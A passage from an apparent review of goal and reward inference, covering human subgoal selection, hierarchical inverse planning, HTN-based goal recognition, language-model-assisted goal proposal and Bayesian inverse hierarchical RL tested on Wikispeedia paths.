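Here |π| is the length of the path, and E is the average over the ways the search could turn out. The middle layer chooses a sequence of subgoals from a set Z, ending at the goal g:

V(s, g) = max [ R(s, z) + V(z, g) ]

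The maximum is over every z in Z and the goal itself, and V(g, g) is 0. The top layer chooses the set Z with the highest average value over all the trips that the person might have to make:

V(Z) = Σ p(s, g) V(s, g)

Suppose the direct route to the post office has 10 steps and takes 40 units of time to find, so its value is −10 − 40 = −50. The route through the café has 12 steps, six to the café and six from there, but each half takes only 8 units to find. Its value is −14 − 14 = −28, so the person goes via the café. If planning took no time, the direct route would be better, at −10 compared with −12.

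The best subgoals depend on how a person searches. Correa and colleagues considered several search algorithms, including iterative deepening, which checks all short paths before trying longer ones and starts again each time it raises the limit on path length. A subgoal halfway along the route reduces the computation this takes. The same subgoal makes a random walk longer, because the walk could often have reached the goal without passing through the subgoal.

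To test the account, Correa and colleagues had 806 participants learn one of 30 networks, each with eight locations. Earlier studies had mostly used networks with obvious bottlenecks, where the main theories agree, so they sampled theirs at random from a much more varied set. After 30 longer trips mixed with short ones, participants answered questions about which locations they would use as subgoals. Among the theories of what people ought to do, the one based on iterative deepening predicted the answers best, ahead of those of Solway and colleagues and Tomov and colleagues. How often a participant had visited each location was a worse predictor, so people weren't just naming familiar places.

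Betweenness centrality, a simple measure of how often a location lies on the shortest paths between other locations, did better still. Its predictions are close to those of the iterative-deepening theory, and Correa and colleagues suggest that people use it as an approximation. But calculating it exactly requires finding the shortest paths between all pairs of locations, which their participants probably didn't do.

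The experiment is much better evidence about which subgoals people name than about whether they use them. Participants were told in the instructions that setting subgoals might help. When a trip had several equally short routes, participants' routes were consistent with the subgoals they later named in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 70.5 per cent expected by chance. This difference is statistically reliable but small. Participants were asked about their subgoals minutes after the trips, which probably weakened the connection between the subgoals they named and the routes they had taken.

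### Plans written as programs

Because plans are hidden, another way to study them is to ask people to write them down. In Lightbot, a game for teaching programming, players write instructions for a robot that has to switch on every light in a grid. They can store a series of actions as a subroutine and call it repeatedly. *Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency in human program induction* (2018) introduced the game as a psychological experiment. *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation* (Correa, Sanborn and colleagues, 2025) used it to study the hierarchies in people's plans, with data from 171 people who had little or no programming experience.

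Each participant worked on ten puzzles and earned more for shorter programs. In one puzzle, the robot needs 18 actions, but a participant who stores "walk, walk, walk, light" as a subroutine and calls it three times can write the solution in 13 instructions. Participants preferred programs with fewer instructions and programs that made the robot take fewer actions, but neither preference fully explained their choices. They also reused subroutines more than a preference for short programs would predict.

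Correa and colleagues model this by making a subroutine more likely each time a person uses it. If someone has made n calls, n_k of them to subroutine k, the next call goes to k with probability n_k / (n + α) and to a new subroutine with probability α / (n + α). For example, if α is 1 and someone has called one subroutine three times and another once, the probabilities are 3/5 for the first, 1/5 for the second and 1/5 for a new one. This model predicted the programs better than the simpler accounts did.

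Before making this comparison, the researchers simplified 461 of the 1,668 programs by replacing subroutines that the participant had called only once with the actions inside them. These participants had grouped actions together even though a subroutine called only once makes a program longer. They may have done so to organize their thoughts, or because they planned to use the subroutine again. The comparison therefore explains which subroutines people reuse, but not all the ways they divide a plan.

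More recent work connects reuse to a person's history. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) models people as storing sequences in compact programs, with a preference for pieces they have already learned. The paper studies sequence learning rather than planning, but if plans work the same way, two people with the same goal and abilities could have different routines because they learned the pieces in a different order.

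### From known goals to hidden ones

In most of these experiments, both the participants and the experimenter knew the goal. Someone who infers goals has to work out the goal and the hierarchy together, usually from actions alone. Correa and colleagues used written programs because hierarchy is hard to infer from action sequences.

An average over many people is also weak evidence about any one of them. In the first ring experiment of Tomov and colleagues, two-thirds of participants went the way the hierarchical model predicted, whereas half of flat planners would have done so by chance. Observing one such choice therefore raises the odds that a person is using the predicted hierarchy by a factor of only 4/3. Some of the remaining third may have divided the ring differently, and others may have chosen at random. The model allows for both, since it draws a separate hierarchy for each simulated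 person and makes 40 per cent of choices at random.

The networks were also tiny, with eight to 15 locations in the navigation studies, and everyone in a group had similar training, whereas drivers learn a city through years of different trips. Records from Wikispeedia, a game in which players click from one Wikipedia article to another, cover a much larger network, but nobody controlled what the players had learned beforehand.

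A hierarchy can predict a person's choices well without being the one that person uses. Ranking subgoals by betweenness centrality or by the computation that iterative deepening requires picks out many of the same ones, although the calculations differ. *Learning to Decompose*, from 2025, reports that human-like subgoal preferences emerge in neural networks that learn to navigate graphs. A learner can therefore have such preferences without a built-in rule for choosing subgoals.

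These gaps matter when a machine relies on the findings. Zhang and colleagues cite the Lightbot study to support their goal-recognition method's assumption that people favour ways of breaking down a task that take less effort. They suggest measuring this effort by, for example, the number of smaller tasks a method contains. But the Lightbot players also favoured routines they had already used. If drivers do the same, a machine that only counts tasks will assign too low a probability to a long plan made from one familiar routine, and may infer the wrong goal.

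## Inferring a goal from the tasks and subgoals that serve it

Goals are easiest to infer when the task itself determines the subgoals. A warehouse worker who has to deliver a box must fetch it first, whatever the worker's habits, so an observer who understands the job already knows part of the plan. Inference is harder with Cundy and Filan's taxi driver, who goes by way of her workplace because she knows the road, not because the trip requires it.

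### Detours in a warehouse

*Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2016) extended inverse planning to jobs of this kind. A worker crosses a small warehouse to one of three destinations, passing three rows of three items. Each job has a destination and one or more lists of items to bring. A list has at most one item from each row, and the worker follows one list on each trip. The rules also encourage workers to pick up extra items if this adds no steps, so when a worker arrives with items 2, 5 and 8, an observer can't tell directly which of them were on the list.

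In the model, the listed items are subgoals. Each step costs 2, and the destination is worth 100 once the worker has collected every item on the list in order. This turns the job into a hierarchical MDP. The worker heads for the first item, then for the next, and finally for the destination, choosing each step by the Boltzmann rule. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each calculated for the subgoal the worker was pursuing at the time:

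P(path | list) = Π P(step | position, current subgoal)

This makes detours very informative. Suppose a worker goes one square to the left and then has to come back. The two wasted steps reduce the total reward by 4. With β at 6, the value Nakahashi and colleagues used, stepping left is exp(−24) times as likely as taking a direct route, or about 4 in 100 billion. But if an item on the left was on the list, stepping left was the best choice. So when a path is direct to an item and direct from there to the destination, but not direct overall, it indicates that the item is a subgoal.

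Passing an item that lies on a direct route is weaker evidence, but it can build up over several trips. If a third of the shortest routes pass item 3, a worker with no interest in it has a 1 in 3 chance of passing it on a single trip, but only a 1 in 6,561 chance of passing it on eight trips in a row.

The observer must also infer how many lists a job has. Nakahashi and colleagues use a nonparametric prior, which sets no upper limit on the number. Under this prior, a list becomes more likely each time a worker uses it, but a new list is always possible. Correa and colleagues later applied the same rule to subroutines. Nakahashi and colleagues set α, which controls the chance of a new list, to 0.015. If seven paths have come from one list, the prior probability that the eighth comes from a new list is 0.015 / 7.015, or about 0.002. The model therefore adds a list only when the existing ones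 explain a path very badly.

In the first experiment, 29 adults judged 22 jobs. For each job, they saw eight paths and said how many lists there were and which items were on each. The model's probability for each list correlated at 0.973 with the share of participants who chose it. The correlation was 0.644 for a version that interpreted each path separately, and 0.495 for a rule that workers wanted everything they collected. In one job, every path included item 5 and at least one other item. Participants concluded that there was one list containing only item 5, and the full model gave the same answer, while the simpler methods produced extra lists.

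This is good evidence that people can infer subgoals when they know the rules. The participants had practised the job, so they knew that workers follow lists and pick up extra items only when this takes no extra effort. The experiment didn't test how they would interpret a worker who got lost.

The second experiment was a simulation in which a helper watched a worker and fetched one item from the last row. The helper guessed which item the worker needed, using the lists it had inferred from earlier trips and the part of the current trip it had seen. Each delivery earned 100 points minus 2 per action. For every set of lists, Nakahashi and colleagues ran 99 deliveries and repeated the test five times. With only a few earlier trips to learn from, the helper did almost as well as one that knew the lists from the start. Helpers using the simpler methods scored lower, and their scores varied much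 more.

The simulated workers always took the best route, which suits a model that treats detours as deliberate. If a real worker took a wrong turn and happened to pass item 4, the model would probably add item 4 to the list. Failure causes a worse problem, because when the model learns from complete trips, it gives zero probability to any list that the worker didn't finish. If a worker set out for item 5 and never reached it, the model would rule out item 5 as a goal.

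### From yes or no to a probability

A hierarchical task network (HTN) can describe jobs with many layers of subtasks. In *Plan and Goal Recognition as HTN Planning* (2018), Höller, Behnke and colleagues showed how to recognise goals in these networks with ordinary planning software. They define a goal as a task at the top of the hierarchy, or several such tasks whose steps can be mixed, such as making pasta and making sauce. A goal explains the observed actions if some plan for it begins with exactly those actions. If the observer may have missed some actions, the plan only has to contain the observed ones in the order they were observed.

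To find such a plan, Höller and colleagues add a new task above all the candidate goals, with one method for each goal. They also change the observed actions so that each leaves a marker that the next one requires, and no plan is complete without the last marker. A standard planner then looks for a plan, and the method it chooses for the new task identifies the goal. One run is enough to find a goal that fits, even among thousands of candidates, and the person's plan doesn't have to be the best one. Running the planner separately for each candidate shows which goals fit.

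A recogniser that only answers yes or no can't show which of several possible goals is most likely, and one odd action can make it rule out the right goal. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone making soup who picks up an onion, chops it, picks up a plate and then goes back to cooking. If no method for making soup includes picking up a plate, the recogniser rejects soup, even though everything else the person did points to it.

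Zhang and colleagues instead calculate a probability for each goal, using a model of how a goal leads to observed actions in three stages. First, the person breaks the goal down into actions, choosing among the methods for each task by a Boltzmann rule:

P(m | task) = exp(−β c(m)) / Σ exp(−β c(m′))

Here c(m) is the cost of method m, and the sum covers every method for the task, so lower-cost methods are more likely. Second, the person puts the actions in order by repeatedly picking one at random from those possible at that point. Third, the observer sees some or all of what the person has done so far. Since the observer doesn't know how far through the plan the person is, the model needs a probability for each stopping point. Zhang and colleagues treated all stopping points as equally likely in their tests.

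The second stage accounts for stray actions by including an extra action that the person could pick at any point. Suppose making soup and making a salad are equally likely goals at the start. The only way to make soup is to pick up an onion, chop it and cook it. The only way to make a salad is to pick up an onion, chop it, pick up a plate and serve.

After the person has picked up and chopped the onion, soup has a likelihood of 1/4, because a plan of three actions has four possible stopping points, including the start. Salad has a likelihood of 1/5. The person then picks up the plate. This fits the salad plan, so the likelihood of salad stays at 1/5, but it is a stray action for soup. At each of the first three steps, the person could have picked either the plate or the next cooking action, so this order has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. With the plate included, there are five stopping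 points, so the likelihood of soup falls to 1/8 × 1/5 = 1/40. The probability of soup is now about 0.11.

Next the person cooks the onion. That was the only action left in the soup plan, so soup stays at 1/40. For salad, cooking is the stray action, and the same calculation gives 1/16 × 1/6 = 1/96. The probability of soup rises to about 0.71. A yes-or-no recogniser would have rejected soup because of the plate and salad because of the cooking, leaving no goal.

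Each goal in this example has only one plan. When a goal has more, adding up all their probabilities takes too long, so Zhang and colleagues compare two plans for each goal. They divide the probability of the best plan that fits the observations by the probability of the best plan overall. This favours goals that make the behaviour unsurprising. Suppose there are two ways to make a sandwich, which take 3 and 5 steps, and one way to make pasta, which takes 6. The observed actions fit the longer sandwich plan and the pasta plan. A recogniser that picks the goal with the shortest fitting plan chooses the sandwich. But someone who wanted a sandwich would normally have made it the shorter way, so Zhang and colleagues' method can favour pasta.

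### How well the recognisers did

Zhang and colleagues tested both approaches on a simulated kitchen with five starters, 30 main dishes and five desserts. These combine into more than 1,000 possible meals, many of which begin with the same actions. The table shows how often each recogniser identified the right meal when given every action up to a certain point.

| Share of the actions seen | Older recogniser | Three-stage model, most probable goal | Three-stage model, top three goals |
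|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.0% | 10.5% | 19.8% |
| 40% | 32.6% | 44.0% | 71.8% |
| 60% | 80.9% | 75.5% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 91.5% | 80.3% | 96.3% |

The three-stage model is more accurate early on, when there is little evidence, but its first choice is worse than the older recogniser's from 60 per cent onwards. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the data, because planning programs had produced the meals at the lowest possible cost. That suits the older recogniser, while the three-stage model assumes more varied behaviour. A simplified version that compared only the costs of plans reached 91.3 per cent at the last point. The top-three column isn't a like-for-like comparison either, because the older recogniser returns only one answer.

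Removing a fifth of the actions at random made the task harder for both. With 80 per cent of the meal complete, the three-stage model's first choice was right 66 per cent of the time and the older recogniser's 86 per cent. A second benchmark, Monroe, has ten types of goal and plans of about ten actions. After a fifth of the plan, the right goal was in the three-stage model's top three in 90 per cent of cases, compared with 65 per cent for the older recogniser. Both reached 100 per cent after 30 per cent of the plan.

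Neither benchmark involved people. The kitchen tests also gave every method the same cost, so they provide no evidence for the assumption that people favour lower-cost methods.

There is even less evidence on stray actions. Zhang and colleagues prove that the right goal keeps some probability after a stray action, provided the planner can insert extra actions and always finds a plan if one exists. They didn't have such a planner, so they only showed how the older recogniser fails on one example, a meal of spaghetti carbonara. When they added a step that put milk in a second pan, the recogniser inferred that the cook was also making vanilla pudding. When they put spaghetti in a third pan instead, it found no plan.

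Even with a suitable planner, the three-stage model would treat stray actions as random. It would therefore make wrong inferences about a cook who picks up a plate too early every time she makes soup, much as the Boltzmann rule does about Laidlaw and Dragan's walker.

### Noise in the plan and noise in the movement

A task network represents only whether a person picks up an onion, so it can't represent a clumsy grip. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) adds a layer of physical movement. Its system interprets demonstrations with a task-and-motion planner of the general kind that Zhi-Xuan had in mind.

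A person demonstrates a task one to three times by remotely controlling a robot. The system then searches for a short program that describes the task, including its goals, the order of its subgoals and any constraints. One such program puts the utensils in a pot, upright and in order of size. Because the program selects objects by description, it also works in a room with different utensils.

To judge a program, the system asks how likely the demonstration would be if the person had been following it. It models the person as making two noisy choices. The person first chooses a high-level plan, such as picking up a mug and placing it on a coaster, and then chooses a movement that carries it out:

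P(plan | task) ∝ exp(−β_plan F)

P(movement | plan) ∝ exp(−β_traj C)

The second rule applies to movements that the planner might propose and that succeed. C is the cost of a movement, such as its length. F measures how costly a plan is to carry out when the chance of failure is taken into account:

F = −(1/β_traj) log(average of exp(−β_traj C))

The average is over movements the planner samples, and those that fail count as zero. Suppose β_traj is 1 and the planner samples ten movements for each of two plans, reaching over a vase and reaching round it. One movement over the vase works, at a cost of 1, and the other nine hit the vase, so F is about 3.3. All ten movements round the vase work, at a cost of 2 each, so F is 2. The model predicts that people will usually reach round the vase, even though the lowest-cost movement goes over it.

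The system also favours more specific programs. If only 1 in 100 of the easy ways to put a mug on a coaster keeps it upright throughout, a demonstration that keeps it upright is about 100 times more likely when the task requires this than when it doesn't. Zandonati and colleagues use this comparison to infer constraints that the person never states. As in the warehouse, a detour suggests a subgoal only if a more direct plan was available.

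Separate noise parameters let the system represent someone who plans well and moves badly, like Steiner's racing driver. But it allows only for inefficient movements, not for failure. It first checks whether the demonstration accomplished the proposed task, and if not, it gives that task a probability of zero. It therefore rules out that someone who drops the mug was trying to put it on the coaster, or that a driver who loses the race was trying to win.

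### Language models as a source of candidate goals

Both noise models need a list of candidate programs, but infinitely many programs could describe a task. Zandonati and colleagues get their candidates from a vision-language model, which takes images and text and can write code. It proposes several programs, drawing on general knowledge about what people tend to want, and the planner scores each one against the demonstration. The model then receives the scores, along with details such as which subgoals failed, and writes improved versions. This repeats for several rounds.

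The researchers tested the system on 35 simulated tasks that involved sliding objects around a table. For comparison, they had the language model criticise and revise its own programs without scores from the planner. On the spatial tasks, such as moving all the red objects to a corner, the full system succeeded in new arrangements 30 per cent of the time after one demonstration and 59 per cent after three. The language model alone succeeded 19 per cent of the time after one and 22 per cent after three. When tasks also involved counting or conditions, the full system succeeded 24 per cent of the time after three demonstrations, compared with 14 per cent for the language model alone. People who watched the demonstrations and described the tasks in words also made many mistakes, and the system identified more tasks from three demonstrations than people did from one.

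On a real robot arm, the system found the right program for three of four long tasks, whether it saw one demonstration or three. Seeing three demonstrations instead of one raised the success rate of its plans in new scenes from 42 to 57 per cent, though four tasks are too few for a precise estimate. The robot sometimes missed or dropped an object even when the plan was right, so its success rate in carrying out plans was lower than its success rate in making them.

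Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) gave the language model a larger role in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*. In their system, LIRAS, a language model turns a description of a situation into a formal model. This formal model covers the possible actions and their effects, and the goals, beliefs and costs a person might have. The language model also converts each picture into a list of objects and their positions. A separate program then runs Bayesian inverse planning on the result.

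In several of the tests, a player in a game had to collect keys and open doors to reach one of four gems. The language model doesn't have to list the subgoals, because once it has written down that a door needs a key, the planner can work out that the player must fetch one first. In one example, the player walked up a few steps and turned right, towards a blue key. When each key opened only one door, people thought the player was probably heading for gem B, because the player could have used closer keys on the left to reach the other gems. When a key could open every door of its colour, people thought A and B were about equally likely, since the blue key would now open both doors on the way to A. LIRAS's estimates changed in the same way, but the language models that answered directly still chose only B.

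Across five versions of the game, each with 20 participants before exclusions, the correlations between LIRAS and human judgments ranged from 0.74 to 0.79. LIRAS predicted the judgments about as well as one half of the participants predicted the other half. When OpenAI's o3 answered directly, its correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.81, and it did slightly better than LIRAS in two versions. In two older experiments, about a student choosing a food truck and an astronaut crossing difficult ground, the correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 for LIRAS and from 0.33 to 0.80 for o3.

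Ying and colleagues also removed the inverse planning and had the language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answer from the formal model it had written. In the two older experiments, the correlations fell to between −0.08 and 0.20. So describing the situation correctly wasn't enough for this language model to interpret behaviour in it. The much stronger language models released since may need less help.

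These tests measure agreement with human observers, who can be wrong about what someone wants. They also leave out the hardest part of proposing goals, because the instructions already named the gems. In everyday life, the right goal may be missing from the list of candidates, and inverse planning cannot then recover it. Zandonati and colleagues' experiments are a better test of proposing goals, since their language model had to generate the descriptions itself.

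### Copying a task without identifying its goal

A robot can succeed at a task even when it has inferred the wrong goal, so Zandonati and colleagues measured separately whether a program matched the person's intention and whether it led to success. On the real robot, the versions without planner scores never found the right program, but some of their plans still succeeded by coincidence. The language model working alone succeeded 10 per cent of the time after three demonstrations.

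Many methods that divide demonstrations into subtasks report only whether the robot succeeds at the task, because they aim to train robots efficiently. *HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016) divides a task at transitions that occur consistently across demonstrations. It then learns a reward function for each subtask and keeps track of the order in which the subtasks have to occur. In simulated parallel parking, a robot trained with these rewards reached an 80 per cent success rate in 32 per cent fewer time-steps than one trained with standard IRL, which doesn't divide the task. When the robot could observe only part of the situation, only the robot trained with HIRL reached that rate. Rewarding each stage helps because the robot can start learning before it has parked successfully.

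Venuto, Chakravorty and colleagues (2020), in *oIRL*, learn options and their rewards at the same time. One neural network learns to distinguish the expert's actions from the robot's, while the robot learns to act so that the network can't tell the difference. The network's estimate that an action came from the expert has the form

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π)

Here π is the probability that the robot would take the action, and f is a score that the network learns. If the robot copies the expert perfectly, D is 0.5 for every action, so f equals the logarithm of π and describes only how the expert behaves.

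Venuto and colleagues get a reward from f by splitting f into a reward and a term for the change in the robot's prospects from one state to the next. The theory behind this assumes that the expert's reward depends only on the state, which the demonstrations do not show. They then test whether the reward still works when the environment changes, for example when a walking robot has parts of a different size. Their method did better than others on a variety of these tests. Passing such a test is stronger evidence that the reward is right than copying the expert is, because many wrong rewards would fail in the new environment. But more than one of the rewards that fit the demonstrations may still pass any particular test.

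Training a robot to park shows how a subgoal can be mistaken for a goal. Suppose one reward function rewards the robot only for ending up in the space, and another also rewards it for first drawing level with the car in front. Both can produce the same flawless parallel parking on a busy street, and the second may train the robot faster. But in a nearly empty car park, where the robot could drive straight into the space, the second might make it take a detour to draw level with a parked car.

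## Inferring rewards from people who rely on learned routines

In Cundy and Filan's example, a taxi driver makes an unnecessary detour past her workplace because she knows the road. An observer who assumes that she weighs up every move will take the detour as evidence that she enjoys the streets near work.

Cundy and Filan designed Bayesian Inverse Hierarchical RL (BIHRL) to infer rewards from people who rely on learned routines. Unlike ordinary Bayesian IRL, it models the person as choosing among options as well as single actions. The modeller can use any family of reward functions with parameters θ, not only a list of items and a destination as in Nakahashi and colleagues' warehouse.

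### Choosing routines, observing movements

In BIHRL, the person applies the Boltzmann rule to options:

P(o | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, o)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, o′))

The sum covers every option o′ available in state s, including the single actions. Q is now the value of an option if the person makes later choices by the same noisy rule, rather than always choosing the best one. An unpractised route of four moves gives the driver four chances to go wrong, and the value of the first move already includes the expected loss from those errors. A routine requires only one choice, after which the driver carries it out reliably.

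Even a careful person's choices can be noisy in this way. Cundy and Filan cite earlier work by Ortega and Braun showing that the Boltzmann rule is the best policy for someone who starts out indifferent between the choices and can put only limited effort into finding out which are good. On this reading, β measures how much effort the person can put in.

If the observer could see which options the driver chose, the likelihood would be simple. It would be the product of the probabilities of her choices:

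P(options | θ) = Π P(o | s, θ)

But the observer sees only actions, and several sequences of options could have produced the same ones. To get the probability of the actions, BIHRL adds up the probabilities of all these sequences:

P(actions | θ) = Σ P(actions | options) × P(options | θ)

The first factor in the sum is the probability that a given sequence of options would produce exactly the observed actions. If every option follows a fixed route, this probability is 1 when the routes match the observed actions and 0 otherwise. If an option is a little noisy, the probability can also be between 0 and 1. Bayes' rule then combines the sum with the prior to give a probability for θ.

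Suppose the driver makes five moves to her workplace and then one move west to blue. On each square before work, she starts the routine "drive to work" with probability 0.4 and makes the next single move along the same route with probability 0.3. At work, she moves west with probability 0.8. She may have started the routine at once, with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. She may have made one single move and then started it, with probability 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.096, or started it even later. Or she may have made all six moves separately, with probability 0.3⁵ × 0.8, about 0.002. Together, the six possible sequences give the trip a probability of about 0.46. Starting the routine at once accounts for 70 per cent of this total.

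### Why the list of explanations grows so fast

Cundy and Filan find the sequences by moving along the observed path one state at a time. At each state, their procedure checks, for every option and every later state on the path, whether the option could have started at the current state, produced exactly the observed moves in between, and stopped at the later state. If so, the procedure adds the option to the end of every sequence that reached the current state and stores the longer sequences under the later state. The list stored under the final state then contains every sequence that explains the whole path.

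This list can become very long. Cundy and Filan calculate that if a path includes m landmarks, and an option could have taken the person to each of them from any of n states, there are n^m possible sequences. The driver's single trip past work had six explanations. Ten such trips in a row would have 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. If people can have routines for reaching any place, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of states. The procedure could discard improbable sequences as it runs, but Cundy and Filan warn that this requires great confidence in the model of the person, because the procedure might discard the true explanation if the model is wrong.

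There is a way round this part of the problem, because the total doesn't require a list. The probability of the driver's next choice depends only on where she is, so the observer can merge all the sequences that reach a given state and keep one running total for them:

F(j) = Σ F(i) × P(one option explains moves i + 1 to j)

Here F(j) is the total probability of all sequences that explain the first j moves, F(0) is 1, and the sum runs over every earlier point i. In the example, F is 0.3 after one move, 0.09 after two, 0.027 after three and 0.0081 after four. It rises to about 0.57 when the driver reaches work, because the routine could have started at any of the five earlier squares. Multiplying by 0.8 for the last move gives 0.46, as before. A path of 20 moves can be cut into stretches in 524,288 ways but contains only 210 different stretches, so this calculation stays manageable even when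 there are too many sequences to list.

The observer also has to work out the value of every option in every state for each candidate reward function. Cundy and Filan report that this planning step took by far the most computation in their largest experiment. In addition, the observer has to know which options the person has.

### The detour past the office

A simplified example shows how much the choice of model can change the conclusion. It treats each trip as a single choice between two whole routes, whereas BIHRL models the driver's choices from square to square.

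The driver could reach blue in four moves but goes past her workplace and takes six. Under the observer's first hypothesis, every street has a reward of −1. Under the second, two streets near her workplace have a reward of 0 instead because she likes them. In a flat model with β at 1, the first hypothesis gives the detour a value of −6 and the direct route −4, so the probability of the detour is exp(−6) / (exp(−6) + exp(−4)), or 0.12. Under the second hypothesis, both routes have a value of −4 and the probability is 0.50. Each detour therefore multiplies the odds that she likes those streets by about 4.2, and five detours multiply them by about 1,300.

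Now suppose that she can choose "drive to work" as a single learned routine, but has never practised the direct route. She would have to work out the direct route as she drove and would probably take some wrong turnings, so its expected cost is 7 instead of 4, whatever she thinks of the streets near work. The detour still costs 6 if all streets cost the same and 4 if two of them are free. She therefore takes the detour with probability 0.73 if all streets cost the same and 0.95 if two are free. Seeing her take it on five trips favours the hypothesis that two streets are free by less than 4 to 1.

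| | Every street costs 1 | Two streets near work are free | Odds after five trips that she likes the streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat model | 0.12 | 0.50 | about 1,300 to 1 |
| Model with a routine | 0.73 | 0.95 | under 4 to 1 |

An observer might start out thinking that the driver is ten times as likely to find the streets near work ordinary as to like them. After seeing her trips, an observer using the flat model would be almost certain that she likes them, while one using the hierarchical model would give this a probability of only 0.27. The trips are weak evidence because a driver with this routine would probably go past work whether or not she liked the streets there. A trip between two places connected by two routes she knows equally well would be much more informative.

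The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumed cost of 7. If the observer instead assumes that the direct route has a cost of only 5 for her, the probabilities become 0.27 and 0.73, and five trips favour the free streets by 148 to 1. So the observer needs to know both which routines the driver has and how badly she would manage without them.

### Tests with simulated drivers

For their first experiment, Cundy and Filan changed Dietterich's taxi world so that up to five of the 25 squares carried no penalty for entering. Such a square could represent light traffic or a street that the driver enjoys. They reported about 6.7 million possible reward functions, which matches the number of ordered lists of up to five squares. But the order makes no difference to the driver, so there are only 68,406 distinct sets.

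That is still too many to evaluate one at a time when each needs its own planning calculation, so they used a random search based on a method by Ramachandran and Amir. The search starts from a random reward function and proposes a slightly different one. If the new function explains the trips better, the search moves to it. If it is only half as probable, the search moves to it half the time and otherwise stays where it is. After many steps, the share of time spent on each reward function approximates its probability. To save time, each calculation starts from the values already worked out for the previous function.

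The simulated driver had routines for going to a square near red and a square near blue, but neither routine led exactly to the marked square. Cundy and Filan compared BIHRL with a flat version of Bayesian IRL on up to five trips. As trips were added, BIHRL kept assigning high probability to the true reward function, while the flat version assigned it less and less. More data made the flat version worse, as it did with Laidlaw and Dragan's walker, because every trip departed from the assumed way of planning in the same way.

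The observer in this experiment knew the driver's routines, but in a second experiment the observer had to infer them along with the reward. There are far too many possible routines to consider them all. Even a routine with a fixed rule specifies an action for each state, so with four moves and 25 squares there are 4²⁵ such routines, or about 10¹⁵. A driver could know any combination of them.

Cundy and Filan therefore considered only sets of up to three routines, each taking the driver by the best route to one of 16 squares near the landmarks. This left 697 sets, including the empty set, which represents a flat planner. At each step, the search now proposed a new reward function and a new set of routines together. After five trips, and with the correct value of β, BIHRL gave the true reward function a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 for the flat version.

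This result is encouraging because the observer didn't have to know the driver's routines. But the observer did know what kind of routines to look for, and the driver's actual routines were among the 697 sets. The remaining probability of 0.45 went to wrong reward functions.

A more serious limitation of both experiments is that Cundy and Filan generated the trips with the model that BIHRL assumes, so the driver chose among options by a Boltzmann rule. The experiments show that BIHRL can recover a reward when its assumptions are true, and that a flat model can be badly wrong in the same conditions. They provide no evidence that people plan this way.

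### Predicting where Wikipedia players are going

For a test with real people, Cundy and Filan used records from Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another in as few clicks as possible. The game used a version of Wikipedia with about 4,000 articles and 120,000 links. Players could see the links on the current page but had to guess what lay beyond them. West and Leskovec (2012), in *Human Wayfinding in Information Networks*, had already analysed more than 30,000 completed paths and found that players still did well. The players' median path was four clicks, not counting those they undid, compared with three for the shortest possible path.

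One player had to follow links from the article on the dik-dik, a small antelope, to the one on Albert Einstein. The player went through water, electron and quantum mechanics, reaching Einstein in four clicks. Going from water to Germany and then to Einstein would have taken three in total. West and Leskovec found that such paths usually begin with a jump to a hub, an article with many links. The starting article had about 30 links on average, while the article reached by the first click had between 80 and 100. After that, players chose articles increasingly similar in content to the target.

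Because the game records the target, researchers can check whether a method infers it correctly. West and Leskovec tested this by giving a program the beginning of a path and having it choose between the real target and a random article the same number of clicks away from the player's current page. Guessing would be right half the time.

In Cundy and Filan's version, the player receives a reward of −1 for each click and 20 for reaching the target. The player's routines lead to the articles that appear most often in the training half of the data. The top five were United States, Europe, United Kingdom, England and Earth. Cundy and Filan tried different numbers of routines and values of β, and kept the combination that made the training paths most probable.

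The model fitted best with about 150 routines, a β of 0.4 for choosing among them and a β of 3.0 for carrying them out. Cundy and Filan find it plausible that a typical player knows one or two hundred topics well enough to navigate to them expertly. Adding the routines halved the negative log probability that the model assigned to the training data. This is equivalent to taking the square root of the probability, so a path with a probability of one in a million without routines would typically have a probability of one in a thousand with them.

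The gain in identifying the target was much smaller, with average accuracy on the other half of the data rising from 62 to 66 per cent. One likely reason is that a routine such as "go to United States" makes a click towards that article probable for almost any target. The model can then predict the click much better, but the click gives little evidence about where the player is going.

BIHRL's accuracy of 66 per cent was similar to that of West and Leskovec's simplest method, which picked the article whose wording was most similar to the player's current page. Their best method was right 80 per cent of the time after three clicks. It used features they designed by hand after studying how people play, such as the number of links on each article and its similarity to the target, and weighted them differently at each step. BIHRL needed no such study and ignored the text of the articles, which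 makes it easier to apply to a new problem, but players clearly use the text.

West and Leskovec also found that passing over a direct link to an article was almost useless as evidence that a player wasn't looking for that article, although they had expected it to rule the article out. They concluded that people often miss the best link because they don't expect it and the article is long. BIHRL doesn't represent this kind of mistake. In Cundy and Filan's model, clicking a direct link to the target is worth 20, while going anywhere else is worth at most −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17. At a β of 0.4, the player would choose the direct link at least 3.3 times as often as any particular choice that leads elsewhere. So whenever a player overlooks the link, the model lowers the probability of the right target.

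### Learned routines or popular pages

The improvement from 62 to 66 per cent doesn't show that players have learned routines for reaching 150 articles. Many of the most visited articles are hubs, and *Textual understanding boost in the WikiRace* (2025) describes the usual pattern as zooming out to a hub and then homing in on the target. A hub gives more ways to continue, so a player who is unsure of the links has good reason to go there even without having practised the route. A flat planner that allowed for this uncertainty might also head for the United States article.

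In *Extrapolating paths with graph neural networks*, Cordonnier and Loukas (2019) trained a neural network called Gretel to predict the rest of a path from its beginning, and gave it the two-target test. They also tested a random walk that never went straight back to the previous page, and a version of this walk that favoured links players had often clicked. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after four articles.

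| Method | Path of five articles | Path of six articles | Path of seven articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 49.6 | 67.3 | 58.2 |
| Random walk favouring popular links | 77.1 | 84.2 | 79.8 |
| West and Leskovec's best method | 80 | 84 | 80 |
| Gretel, trained to predict the target | 82.2 | 89.2 | 84.6 |

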